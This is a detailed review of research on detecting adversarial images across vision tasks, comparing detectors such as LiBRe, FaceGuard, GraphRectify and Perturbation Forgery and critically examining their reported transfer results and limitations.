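Scores were lower on COCO, where the worst result was 0.936, for BIM, compared with 0.983 on ImageNet. Object detection itself also got slightly worse, with mAP@.5 falling by 0.014, or about 2.5% of its original value. This measure has a maximum of 1 and counts a box as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

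The COCO attacks only raised the total loss. They included no patches, and the paper did not test hiding, appearing or mislabelling attacks separately. It reports no results for other attack detectors on COCO, so it is hard to tell whether 0.936 was good for the time.

### Why features carry over better than class probabilities

Earlier Bayesian detection methods often measured how much the class probabilities varied. Open-set face recognition doesn't produce class probabilities, and 20 copies of an object detector's last layers may not produce the same boxes, which makes their probabilities hard to compare. U is computed from features, which all three networks produce before their output, so its formula is the same for each task.

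Deng and colleagues also compared the two signals in an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method. They ran it on ImageNet, where both signals are available:

| Method and signal | FGSM | C&W | PGD | DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiBRe, feature variance | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| LiBRe, class-probability variance | 0.708 | 0.107 | 0.361 | 0.650 |
| MC dropout, feature variance | 0.607 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.628 |
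| MC dropout, class-probability variance | 0.759 | 0.013 | 0.049 | 0.752 |

On PGD, LiBRe scored 0.994 with feature variance and 0.361 with class-probability variance. Since 0.361 is below chance, the copies' class probabilities usually varied more on clean images than on attacked ones. This is probably because PGD drives the wrong label's probability close to 1 in every copy, so the copies agree on the wrong answer, whereas they may differ slightly on a difficult clean image. Deng and colleagues offer a related explanation, that turning features into class probabilities discards information unrelated to the label, including information an attack detector could use.

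The comparison somewhat favours features, because LiBRe's noise training acts on them directly. But MC dropout had no noise training, and its scores on PGD were even further apart, at 1.000 with features and 0.049 with class probabilities. On FGSM and DIM, MC dropout did better with class probabilities. Feature variance is therefore not always the stronger signal, and the better argument for using it across tasks is that it is available in all three.

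### An attack on the variance score

In the main experiments, the attacker could compute gradients through all 20 copies but used them only to change the output. In an appendix that appears in the preprint but not the conference version, Deng and colleagues tested a stronger attacker who also tries to keep U small. They ran this adaptive attack only on ImageNet.

LiBRe's AUROC fell to between 0.04 and 0.25 for seven of the ten attacks. It dropped from 0.994 to 0.221 on PGD and from 0.985 to 0.036 on C&W. LiBRe still scored above 0.96 on DIM and on two versions of FGSM, but an attacker could choose a different attack.

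The appendix doesn't report how many of these images still fooled the classifier, so some may have escaped detection only because the attack had failed. Even so, Deng and colleagues concede that an attacker with full knowledge of LiBRe would probably defeat it, and they suggest training it on such attacks as future work. There is no equivalent test for faces or object detection.

### What changed from task to task

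Deng and colleagues describe LiBRe's design as "task and attack agnostic". The formula and the training procedure were indeed the same each time, but the settings were not:

| Setting | ImageNet | Faces | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied part | Last residual block | Last residual block | Three output blocks, for features at different scales |
| Cap γ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Weight α | 1 | 100 | 0.02 |
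| Maximum noise per pixel value, drawn at random from | 8/255 to 32/255 | 16/255 to 32/255 | 16/255 to 32/255 |
| Passes over the training data | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The weight α was 5,000 times as large on faces as on COCO. Some adjustment is normal because features and losses have different scales in different networks, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean the method is fragile. But anyone who fits LiBRe to a new system has to find suitable values. This was easy on ImageNet, where the researchers chose γ after seeing that U was usually below 0.5 on normal images, and left α at 1 without tuning it.

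For face recognition, LiBRe tuned some settings on a separate validation set. If that set included attacked images, the method benefited more from known attacks than its training procedure suggests.

The noise settings also assume that the defender roughly knows the attacker's budget of 16/255, since the ranges start at either half or all of that budget and end at twice it. This budget is large, and smaller changes are probably harder to detect. LiBRe's scores were much lower when Wang and colleagues later tested it at 4/255.

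Each task also required its own network, labelled training data and fine-tuning. LiBRe is therefore an example of method transfer, but it provides no evidence of detector transfer because Deng and colleagues never moved a trained attack detector from one task to another.

Transferring a method between tasks is still valuable because refitting LiBRe takes relatively little work. It requires four to six passes over the training data and no adversarial images, whereas KD and LID need new ones for every attack. However, the operator must be able to change the protected model and, for object detection, accept a small loss in mAP.

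The different settings also make it hard to compare the tasks. The COCO experiments used a different network, different data and fewer attacks than the ImageNet experiments. The lower AUROC on COCO could mean that attacks on object detectors are harder to detect, but it could equally come from the choice of network or from less careful tuning.

### Later studies of all three tasks

No attack detector from 2025 or 2026 seems to have detection scores on all three tasks, although a limited search could have missed one. Words such as "universal" and "unified" in recent titles usually don't refer to the range of vision tasks. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, tested eight types of attack, all on photographs of faces. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) covers adversarial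 images only for classification. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their detector, which is based on text descriptions, on three datasets, all for classification.

Two broader studies cover versions of all three tasks, but their defences correct the system's answer, so the studies report accuracy or attack success instead of AUROC. One of them, *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2024), presents DIFFender, which is designed to find and repair adversarial patches. DIFFender adds noise to the image and has a diffusion model remove the noise twice, once guided by a text prompt and once with an empty prompt. The two results differ most where the patch is, so DIFFender marks that region and has the diffusion model repaint it.

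Wei and colleagues tuned DIFFender's prompts on eight attacked ImageNet pictures, then used it on faces without retuning. Face recognition accuracy rose from 56.3% to 81.1% under one patch attack, and from 42.8% to 60.7% under an attack with realistic stickers. This result is closer to detector transfer than anything in the LiBRe study. However, the tuned prompts contributed little, since DIFFender with empty prompts already reached 79.3% and 57.2%. Most of the benefit on faces came from the diffusion model, which was trained on a huge and varied collection of images.

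DIFFender worked less well for pedestrian detection in infrared images. After the original version had processed unattacked images, the object detector YOLOv3 missed the pedestrian in 42.2% of them. Wei and colleagues then added an infrared-specific element to the prompts and two new training losses, which reduced the miss rate to 7.0%. The infrared test changed both the task and the type of camera, so the result doesn't show which change caused the problem.

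Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the other defence, REIN-EAD, on face recognition, classification of 3D objects and vehicle detection in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*. Three of LiBRe's five authors also worked on it. REIN-EAD moves the camera, updating its interpretation of the scene after each view and then choosing the next angle, aiming to make its prediction more accurate and more certain over several steps. A patch that misleads the model from one angle may be inconsistent with the other views.

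Without a defence, patches that hide vehicles lowered average precision in a driving simulator from 81.0 to between 28 and 39, on a scale of 0 to 100. With REIN-EAD, average precision stayed at about 82 or higher. On faces, the strongest adaptive attack succeeded in 7.4% of impersonation attempts and 14.4% of evasion attempts, compared with 100% for both on the undefended system. On 3D objects, an adaptive attack still succeeded 29.0% of the time.

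The choice of angle mattered for these results. In one test on faces, a strong patch attack succeeded 76.8% of the time when the camera moved at random and 7.4% with the full method.

Like LiBRe, REIN-EAD is an example of method transfer, because Yang and colleagues trained it separately for each task, on top of a different network each time. It also needs several views of the same scene, so it could protect a robot or a car but couldn't check a single uploaded photograph.

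## Does a detector trained on attacks against a face classifier catch attacks on face matching?

Deng and colleagues fine-tuned LiBRe separately for each task. Earlier, in 2019, Massoli and colleagues trained detectors on attacks against a face classifier, then used them without retraining on attacks against face matching, where the system compares feature vectors. The network and the attacks are now old, but the experiment is still useful because it directly tests whether detectors transfer between two tasks.

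### A path of 8,000 distances

The protected model was a 50-layer face network whose layers form 16 blocks. It was trained on photographs of 8,631 people. Massoli and colleagues ran their experiments on photographs of 500 other people, with about 340 per person.

The attack detector uses a reference point for every person at every block. This is either the centroid, which is the average of the features the block computes for that person's photographs, or the medoid, which is the features of the most typical photograph. For each new image, the detector measures how far the image's features are from each of the 500 reference points at each of the 16 blocks. The resulting 16 × 500 = 8,000 distances describe the image's path through the network.

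A small neural network then classifies the path as clean or adversarial. Massoli and colleagues tried a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which takes all 8,000 numbers at once, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the blocks in order, 500 numbers at a time. They also tried both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity for comparing features.

Suppose there are only three blocks and two people, Anna and Ben, and an attacker alters a photograph of Anna. The distances to Anna's and Ben's reference points might look like this:

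| Block | Clean photograph (Anna / Ben) | Targeted attack (Anna / Ben) | Untargeted attack (Anna / Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |
| 2 | 3 / 6 | 4 / 5 | 3 / 6 |
| 3 | 1 / 8 | 8 / 1 | 4.2 / 4.1 |

Small pixel changes hardly affect the first block's output, so the targeted image starts out like any photograph of Anna but ends up close to Ben. The detector can learn that such a late switch is unusual. The untargeted attack stops as soon as the image is slightly closer to Ben than to Anna, and a bad photograph of Anna could well follow a similar path.

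To train and test the detectors, Massoli and colleagues took 20 photographs of each person, left 10 clean and altered the other 10. They used the BIM, MI-FGSM and C&W attacks on the 500-person classifier. The best detector averaged an AUROC of 0.960 on targeted attacks and 0.819 on untargeted ones. Untargeted C&W was by far the hardest to detect, and no version of the detector scored above 0.615 on it.

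### Fooling a classifier is not the same as fooling a matcher

Massoli and colleagues then removed the classification layer and compared faces by cosine similarity. They set the threshold at 0.448, where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal.

They attacked this system with the deep-feature attack of Sabour and colleagues, adding a nearest-neighbour search that repeatedly checked which of the 500 people the altered image most resembled. A targeted attack stopped once the closest match was the chosen person, and an untargeted attack stopped once it was anyone other than the original person. Both versions succeeded by this standard about 96% of the time.

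The table shows how these attacks and C&W affected face verification. The deep-feature attacks had a perturbation budget of 5/255, and larger budgets made little difference to impersonation.

| Attack | Different-person pairs accepted, before and after | Same-person pairs rejected, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-feature, targeted | 4.0% → 92.8% | 5.4% → 18.9% |
| Deep-feature, untargeted | 19.9% → 81.5% | 4.1% → 9.9% |
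| C&W, targeted | 50.5% → 34.9% | 4.0% → 17.1% |
| C&W, untargeted | 8.0% → 9.3% | 4.0% → 6.2% |

For impersonation, the deep-feature attack was far more effective than the classifier attacks. An attack on a classifier succeeds when the target's score is the highest of 500, which can happen while the image is still quite far from the target, whereas an attack on a matcher succeeds only if the features are close. Massoli and colleagues measured these distances and found that images from the classifier attacks stayed farther from the centre of their new identity than images from deep-feature attacks.

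However, the drop from 50.5% to 34.9% is weak evidence. At this threshold the system should accept about 4% of random different-person pairs, but it accepted about half of the pairs in this set before any attack, so the set can't be a comparable sample. Massoli and colleagues call C&W's behaviour here "unpredictable" and don't explain the 50.5% starting value. The untargeted C&W result, a rise from 8.0% to 9.3%, supports the same conclusion and has a more believable baseline.

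For evasion, the difference between the attacks was much smaller. Targeted C&W made the system reject 17.1% of same-person pairs, compared with 18.9% for the targeted deep-feature attack. In an earlier study, *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018) also found that two classifier attacks made the face network VGG-Face much worse at verification. The attacks were DeepFool and a universal perturbation, a single noise pattern that works on many images. So an attack on a classifier can stop a face from matching other images of the same person, but it may not make the face match someone else.

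The targeted deep-feature attack had the opposite weakness. The system accepted over 90% of the attack's images as the target but rejected fewer than 20% as the original person, so many probably matched both people.

### The transfer result

Massoli and colleagues next gave the deep-feature images to the detectors they had trained on classifier attacks. The preprint reports AUROCs for four versions, with ranges covering budgets of 5/255 to 10/255:

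| Attack detector | Targeted deep-feature attacks | Untargeted deep-feature attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, Euclidean distance | 0.976 to 0.980 | 0.467 to 0.492 |
| LSTM, cosine similarity | 0.972 to 0.978 | 0.530 to 0.573 |
| LSTM, Euclidean distance | 0.968 to 0.972 | 0.671 to 0.700 |
| MLP, cosine similarity | 0.908 to 0.915 | 0.571 to 0.609 |

The preprint's conclusion reports 98% for targeted attacks and 70% for untargeted ones, but these figures come from two different detectors. The MLP that scored 0.980 on targeted attacks was slightly worse than chance on untargeted ones, so an operator would have to choose one detector or combine them.

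The journal version fixes this by reporting only the LSTM with Euclidean distance, and its conclusion gives 97% and 70%. The individual scores and the face verification results are unchanged from the preprint. The journal version also introduces an inconsistency, because Massoli and colleagues describe the detector in the text as using cosine similarity but label it as Euclidean in the results table. The numbers match the preprint's Euclidean version, so the table is probably right.

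### Why untargeted attacks were harder to detect

Massoli and colleagues suggest that untargeted attacks are hard to detect because they stop while the image is still close to the original. A detector that uses distances then has little evidence of an attack.

Their other results fit this explanation. The LSTM with Euclidean distance scored only about 0.6 on untargeted C&W, which was in its training data and also searches for a small change. It scored a little better on untargeted deep-feature attacks (0.671 to 0.700). On targeted attacks, it did better on the new deep-feature images (0.968 or more) than on the familiar C&W images (0.857 to 0.871). So the switch from classification to matching doesn't seem to have hurt the detector much. How far the attack moved the image's features mattered more.

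Massoli and colleagues didn't test this directly by letting the untargeted attack continue past its stopping point and checking whether the AUROC rose. Continuing the attack would also have produced more useful attack images. The untargeted images changed the nearest-neighbour answer 96.8% of the time, but the system rejected only 9.9% to 12.5% of them when it compared them with another photograph of the same person. Someone trying to evade face verification would have to push the features further, which might make the image easier to detect.

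The missed images still matter because most of them passed as somebody else, and an intruder who doesn't mind which employee they pass as could use such an image. An untargeted attack moves an image towards the nearest other identity, so the new identity is often a lookalike. This would explain why the system accepted 19.9% of these pairs before the attack.

### How general is the detector?

Massoli and colleagues argue that their results matter for the idea of a "universal" adversarial detector, since attacks with different goals seem to leave similar traces in a network's inner layers. The results on targeted attacks support a modest version of this claim. The detector was not trained on deep-feature attacks, but it detected the targeted ones almost as well as any attack in its training data.

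But very little changed for the detector. The 16 blocks it reads, the 500 people and their reference points were the same in both experiments. Only the step after the blocks differed, with a classification layer in one and a similarity comparison in the other. The experiment is therefore closer to a test on an unseen attack than to a test on a new system, and it gives no reason to expect that the detector would work on another face network, let alone on an object detector.

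The method can be retrained for ordinary pictures, however. In the journal version, Massoli and colleagues trained the same design on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and so needs only ten reference points per layer. It scored between 98.4 and 99.3 out of 100 on four attacks. The team had published the technique in 2018, before applying it to faces, so this is another case of a method transferring between kinds of image after retraining.

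The journal version adds an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to lower its alarm score during the deep-feature attack. When this goal had the same weight as fooling the matcher, about 20% of the images escaped detection. When it had ten times the weight, about 99% escaped, although a few showed faint visible distortion.

### People without a reference point

Massoli and colleagues tested only images of people who had their own reference points, so it's unclear whether the detector would work on images of strangers, which an open-set system also has to handle.

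A detector trained on attacks against a face classifier could in principle catch attacks on face matching, because a stranger's photograph has 8,000 distances to the reference points, just like a known person's. But a clean photograph of a known person ends up very close to one reference point, while a stranger's may not end up close to any. A detector that has learned to expect a close match might therefore flag strangers as adversarial. It might also miss attacks that impersonate a known person, because those do produce a close match.

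The simplest check would be to compute reference points for 250 of the people and test on the other 250. Massoli and colleagues don't report such a test, but a later study provides some evidence. In *FaceGuard*, Deb, Liu and Jain (2020) retrained several published attack detectors on the CASIA-WebFace face dataset and tested them on another, LFW, after removing the 84 people who appeared in both. They used six evasion attacks. Three were gradient attacks (FGSM, PGD and DeepFool). The others were AdvFaces, which generates noise around the eyes, nose and mouth, GFLM, which warps the shape of the face, and SemanticAdv, which changes prominent facial features.

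The comparison includes the detector of Massoli and colleagues and one by Goswami and colleagues, which measures how far a network's hidden-layer responses are from their averages on undistorted images. A third, by Gong and colleagues, is a general-purpose detector, a small neural network that takes only the image as input and was first tested on digits and everyday objects. The table gives each detector's accuracy on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, so chance is 50%.

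| Attack detector | Attacks in training | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | AdvFaces | GFLM | SemanticAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massoli and colleagues (LSTM) | All six | 71.5 | 76.4 | 88.3 | 75.4 | 53.8 | 55.2 |
| Massoli and colleagues (LSTM) | First three | 74.6 | 86.4 | 94.7 | 62.4 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Goswami and colleagues | All six | 84.6 | 91.3 | 89.8 | 76.5 | 53.0 | 81.1 |
| Gong and colleagues | All six | 98.9 | 97.9 | 95.9 | 92.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
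| Gong and colleagues | First three | 94.5 | 92.2 | 94.1 | 68.6 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| FaceGuard | None of the six | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |

The LSTM detector of Massoli and colleagues averaged 70% accuracy on new people when it was trained on all six attacks. When it was trained only on gradient attacks, it practically failed on GFLM and SemanticAdv. Its accuracy on DeepFool was 94.7%, so it passed at least 89% of clean images. With that many clean images passed, its overall accuracy of 50% on GFLM means that it caught at most about 11% of the warped faces.

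These results cast doubt on the claim of generality, but they don't show that strangers were the cause, because the dataset and the attacks also changed. Deb and colleagues also fixed every detector's threshold at 0.5, and a poorly placed threshold can lower accuracy even when the AUROC is good. They don't explain which of the more than 10,000 people in the training set they used as reference points.

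Another explanation for the poor results, from Deb and colleagues, is that a face network's features mostly describe who the person is and contain little that would reveal an attack. LiBRe's scores of 0.998 or more on open-set face recognition suggest otherwise, at least when the perturbations are large and the network has been fine-tuned to make attacks stand out. Raw distances between features may be a weaker signal than disagreement between copies of a layer.

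### How FaceGuard trains without known attacks

FaceGuard's own detector did best in the comparison, although it had trained on none of the six attacks. It trains instead on new adversarial faces that a generator network produces throughout training. Deb and colleagues reward the generator for making the face stop matching its owner, keeping the change small, keeping the result realistic, and producing different noise each time for the same photograph. The detector, a small network that reads only the image, learns to distinguish these faces from real ones. A third network, the purifier, learns to remove the noise.

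Training the detector alongside the generator was essential. When Deb and colleagues finished training the generator before training a detector on its output, the detector's accuracy on AdvFaces fell from 99.8% to 52.0%. A finished generator varies its noise, but one that is still learning also changes its style, so the detector can't specialize in one style.

FaceGuard was trained on attacks against one face network, FaceNet, and tested on attacks against another, ArcFace. It wrongly flagged 28 of 9,164 real photographs and missed 46 of 54,984 adversarial ones. Of the 46 missed images, 44 were warped by GFLM. This is stronger evidence that the detector transfers than a test on a single network would be.

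However, many of the test images failed to fool ArcFace, which still matched 68% of the GFLM images and 70% of the SemanticAdv images to the right person. The changes were also often large. GFLM's images had an average structural similarity of only 0.55 to the originals, where 1 means identical. In a separate test, Deb and colleagues found that FaceGuard's detection scores rise with the size of the perturbation, so fainter attacks could be harder to catch. This agrees with Massoli and colleagues' explanation for untargeted attacks. FaceGuard's results also don't cover impersonation attacks.

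### Do detectors from object recognition fail on faces?

Kilany and Mahfouz give little evidence in their August 2025 *Scientific Reports* survey that detection methods from object recognition often fail on face verification networks, as they claim. If the methods do often fail there, that is a serious obstacle to moving attack detectors between tasks.

Kilany and Mahfouz report no experiment of their own on this point. They cite two papers by Carlini and Wagner and one by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, all showing that attackers can defeat defences built for classifiers. These results are a good reason to distrust those defences, but they don't show that the defences get worse when the network extracts features instead of assigning labels.

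The sentence closely resembles one in FaceGuard (2020), which cites the same three papers and a fourth of the same kind. Both sentences have "the attacks" as their grammatical subject, so they literally mean that attacks fail to detect attacks. The intended subject is presumably the detection methods, but neither paper specifies which ones.

FaceGuard's comparison partly contradicts the claim. The detector by Gong and colleagues came from object recognition, but after retraining on faces it averaged 97.5%, well above every earlier face-specific detector in the test, including those of Goswami and colleagues (79.4%) and Massoli and colleagues (70.1%). It may have done well because it takes only the image as input. Two other general-purpose methods averaged 77.0% and 74.3%, similar to the face-specific detectors.

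The survey also claims, with better support, that detectors for adversarial faces have only been effective when the people are few and the same in training and testing. The experiments of Massoli and colleagues fit this description, and FaceGuard's test shows what can happen with new people. But testing a method only on known people doesn't show that it fails on strangers, and LiBRe is a counterexample to the survey's claim because its face tests were open-set.

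So the survey's warning is too broad. Methods that need class probabilities can't run on an open-set matcher. For methods that use the image or the network's features, success seems to depend on the method and its training data.

### Adversarial images and printed faces

Presentation attack detection is a separate line of research on protecting face recognition, though its similar name can cause confusion. It looks for people who show the camera something false, such as a printed photograph, a video on a phone or a silicone mask. According to *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning* (2025), these physical attacks happen before the camera captures an image, while digital attacks, including adversarial ones, alter an existing image.

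The difference matters because a presentation attack may not contain any adversarial pattern. In *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who wears a T-shirt with another person's face on it. The attacker hides their real face, and the system finds the printed one and compares it with the target's photograph. In earlier work by the same group, two face recognition systems accepted about 99% of such attempts.

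Nobody has optimised the printed face to mislead a network. The system correctly identifies whose face it is, and its only error is to treat the face as that of the person at the camera. A detector that checks for adversarial noise or an unusual path of activations through the network may therefore have nothing to detect.

The attack takes some effort. Ibsen and colleagues tested three face detectors on 1,608 images of eight people wearing 100 different shirts with faces printed on them. The detectors found the printed face over 99% of the time, but they also found the wearer's real face in most poses, even behind a face mask. Only covering the face with both hands hid it well, lowering its average detection rate to 7.6%. A border guard would probably notice someone doing this, but it might go undetected at an unattended gate.

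Presentation attack detectors that mostly used a cropped face did poorly on the face-printed shirts. The best had an equal error rate of about 12.5%, meaning that at the threshold where its two error rates matched, it missed about 12.5% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 12.5% of genuine images. Cropping removes the most obvious clue, that the face is on someone's chest.

Ibsen and colleagues therefore use the whole image. One object detector finds the person and another finds faces. The method flags an attack if the gap between the top of the person's box and the top of the lowest face box is too large. On their database, this rule separated attacks from genuine images perfectly.

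The test was fairly easy, with one person at a time in front of a plain white wall. It also included only 152 genuine images, from 19 people. Even if these were all independent, a method that wrongly flags 2% of genuine images on average would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Ibsen and colleagues note that the rule could miss an attacker who holds the shirt up in front of their own face. It would also miss a digitally altered portrait, because the face is where it should be.

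Some attacks are both physical and digital. For example, an attacker can wear glasses with a pattern that was optimised against a network. An operator can't always know in advance which kind of attack to expect, and recent work tries to detect both with one model.

A model that detects both physical and digital attacks needs training data that covers both. Two early collections, GrandFake and JFSFDB, combine existing datasets that each contain only certain types of attack. A detector trained on them could learn to recognise the camera or the people in each dataset instead of the attack. *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a later dataset, UniAttackData, that reduces this problem by including every type of attack for every person.

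## Can a trained detector be moved to another network or another kind of image?

Massoli and colleagues kept the same face network in both experiments. In practice, operators sometimes replace their networks or apply them to new kinds of image. Either change can make a trained attack detector useless, but for different reasons.

### Why a new network breaks a detector that reads features

A detector that uses a network's internal features takes a fixed number of them as input. In their GraphRectify experiments (October 2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far took features from four stages of each classifier. These stages have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels in ResNet18, and 24, 32, 96 and 1,280 in MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones. A detector built for the 64 channels of ResNet18's first stage therefore can't accept the 24 channels of MobileNetV2's.

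Matching sizes wouldn't be enough, because separately trained networks don't necessarily put the same information in the same channel. Suppose one channel of the old network has a value of about 2 on clean images and 5 on attacked ones, so the detector flags values above 3.5. In the new network, the same channel might have a value of 6 on clean images and 4 on attacked ones, so the detector would flag both. Moving the threshold wouldn't help, because the clean images now have the higher values.

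Something like this seems to happen in practice. The stages of ResNet18 and ResNet34 have the same sizes, so Vashagh and Razavi-Far could connect a detector trained on one network to the other without any random connections. The detector's AUROC was still only 0.444 when they moved it from ResNet18 to ResNet34, and 0.311 in the other direction. The random connections therefore can't be the only reason for the low overall average of 0.299, although attacks that targeted the detector itself also lowered these scores.

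### How GraphRectify adapts a detector

GraphRectify starts with a detector for the old classifier, which works in four steps:

1. Average each channel at the four stages, which gives one number per channel.
2. Convert each stage's numbers into a vector of 128 numbers, using a small trainable layer. These four vectors are the nodes of a graph.
3. Calculate how similar the nodes are, and mix into each node some information from the nodes most similar to it. Do this mixing twice.
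4. Summarise the nodes and their similarities, and let a small network turn the summary into a detection score.

The mixing weights come from cosine similarity, with negative values counted as 0. Suppose a node has similarities of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3 to the other three. Its own weight is 2, which is its similarity of 1 to itself plus a fixed bonus of 1. The weights total 2.7, so 74% of the mix comes from the node itself, 19% from the first of the other nodes, 7% from the second and none from the third. An attack that changes the later stages more than the early ones would alter these weights, and the detector could learn from that change.

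Vashagh and Razavi-Far train this detector on clean images and PGD attacks against the old classifier. When a new classifier arrives, they keep the graph and the scoring network fixed. They train new conversion layers, as well as a correction for each node:

ṽ = v_new + 0.1 · tanh(R(v_new, v_old))

Here v_new is the node from the new classifier, v_old is the matching node from the old classifier for the same image, and R is a small trainable network. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the correction can't change any of the node's 128 numbers by more than 0.1.

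The formula requires v_old for every image, so the operator has to keep running the old classifier after replacing it.

The table gives average AUROCs over three image collections: CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which show animals and vehicles, and SVHN, which shows street numbers.

| Old → new classifier | Old detector, unchanged | New detector from scratch | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 → ResNet34 | 0.444 | 0.855 | 0.879 |
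| ResNet34 → ResNet18 | 0.311 | 0.883 | 0.900 |
| ResNet18 → MobileNetV2 | 0.141 | 0.781 | 0.850 |

GraphRectify did best in all three cases, but the parts it reuses may have little to do with this. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept the old graph and left out the correction, the overall average was 0.819, below the 0.840 of a new detector. The average was also 0.819 when they kept the correction but replaced the old classifier's features (v_old) with zeros. The gain appeared only when the detector also received those features.

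A simpler explanation is therefore that features from two networks are more informative than features from one. Training a new detector from scratch on both networks could test this. So could leaving the old detector attached to the old classifier, which has to run anyway, and checking whether it catches attacks on the new classifier. The paper reports neither test.

### How much data the new network needs

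Adapting GraphRectify takes labelled images and fresh attacks on the new classifier. The next table shows how the average AUROC depends on the share of the training images available for this:

| Share of training images | New detector from scratch | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.789 | 0.764 |
| 5% | 0.850 | 0.878 |
| 10% | 0.856 | 0.903 |
| 25% | 0.854 | 0.918 |
| 100% | 0.850 | 0.918 |

On CIFAR-10, 1% is 420 images and 5% is 2,100. With very few images, training a new detector worked better than reusing an old one, even though this is when an operator would most like to reuse one. On STL-10, which has far fewer labelled images, the new detector still did better at 5%, and the two performed almost the same at 10%.

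The scores probably stop rising at 25% because training was limited. Each pass used at most 20 batches of 128 images, and training on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 lasted only five passes, so no detector on those datasets received more than 100 updates. This limit may have held back the new detectors in particular, because they had more to learn. But it can't explain the whole difference, because on SVHN, with 30 passes and all the data, GraphRectify scored 0.954 and the new detector scored 0.821.

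### Training on forged noise

A detector that takes only the image as input does not depend on the protected model, so it can still run when that model is replaced. Moitra, Kim and Panda (2022), in *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*, trained three such detectors on attacks against MobileNet-v2, ResNet18 and VGG16. All three also worked well on attacks against other networks. However, a detector of this kind failed to detect FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label.

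Perturbation Forgery (CVPR 2025) also takes only the image as input. Wang and colleagues designed it to recognise many attacks after training on noise from one. They run FGSM on 1,000 images, subtract the originals from the results, and calculate the mean μ and covariance Σ of the noise. The covariance describes how much each value varies and which values vary together.

For each training batch i, they alter both slightly:

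μᵢ = μ + αᵢmᵢ and Σᵢ = Σ + βᵢVᵢ

The vector mᵢ and the matrix Vᵢ contain random numbers, and αᵢ and βᵢ set the size of the change. Drawing noise from a slightly different distribution each time should cover attacks the detector was not trained on.

This noise would cover the whole image, but generative attacks and patches concentrate their changes in small areas, so Wang and colleagues apply a mask. One model finds the most prominent object, and another finds the regions a classifier relied on. The mask keeps noise only where at least one of these models marks a region and an edge filter also finds fine detail. They add the masked noise to half the images in the batch, label these as adversarial, and train an ordinary image network to distinguish them from the untouched half.

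The edge filter is essential for detecting most generative attacks. Removing it lowered the AUROC on Diff-Attack, which uses a diffusion model, from 0.922 to 0.523, but barely changed the AUROC on CDA, a GAN attack whose noise covers more of the image.

Wang and colleagues' detector still worked well when the protected model changed. They estimated the noise from attacks on a WideResNet-28 and tested the detector on attacks against ResNet50 and ResNet101. All the AUROCs were between 0.993 and 0.999. Both networks classified CIFAR-10 images, so the task and the kind of image stayed the same.

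### Is adversarial noise Gaussian?

Perturbation Forgery draws its noise from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. Wang and colleagues argue that clean and adversarial images are both Gaussian, so the difference between them must be Gaussian too. But the difference between two Gaussian quantities need not be Gaussian when they depend on each other, as clean and adversarial images do. It is also doubtful that photographs are Gaussian.

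FGSM's changes to an image are clearly not Gaussian. With a budget of 4/255, it changes almost every pixel value by exactly +4 or −4. A Gaussian with the same mean and spread would put about 38% of the changes between −2 and +2, but FGSM puts practically none there.

The covariance estimate is also rough. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, but an estimate from 1,000 noise images can capture variation in at most 999 independent directions. It has no variation in the remaining two-thirds or so of the directions until the random changes add some.

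Yet the detector works well, so it apparently doesn't need an accurate noise model. Wang and colleagues also tried a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which describes only the direction of the noise. On CIFAR-10, this changed the AUROC by at most 0.0024 on any of nine attacks. Starting from a different attack than FGSM also made little difference. The detector may learn to flag faint, unnatural noise whatever its exact distribution.

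A detector moved to another kind of image could flag harmless noise as an attack. The proof that different attacks have similar noise relies only on the perturbation budget, the limit on how much an attack can change the image, so it also applies to weak camera grain. The detector flagged 1.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images at its standard threshold, but the paper reports no test on grainy or heavily compressed images.

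### One detector for everything, or one for each dataset?

Wang and colleagues evaluated Perturbation Forgery on ordinary images and faces. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.986 to 0.994 on eight gradient attacks and stronger benchmark attacks, and 0.922 to 0.988 on five generative attacks. On faces, its AUROC ranged from 0.922 on AMT-GAN, which generates adversarial make-up, to 0.9999 on stickers, glasses and masks. These scores would be remarkable if they all came from a single trained detector.

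The paper's results probably come from several detectors, although the phrase "on all the above datasets" could mean that one shared detector was trained. The supplement lists poor transfer between datasets as a limitation and recommends joint training, which would make little sense if the main detector had already been trained jointly. The supplement's joint detector for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet100 also has slightly different scores from the main results. The face results therefore most likely show that the method works when a detector is trained on faces, not that a detector trained on other images can be moved to them.

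The supplement tests whether a detector transfers between two collections of ordinary images. A detector that Wang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.398 to 0.428 on ImageNet100, worse than chance. Training on both collections raised the score to 0.990 to 0.995.

The noise estimated on CIFAR-10 still worked when the detector was trained on ImageNet100 images, and scores stayed between 0.987 and 0.994. So the detector mainly needs to learn what clean images in the new dataset look like.

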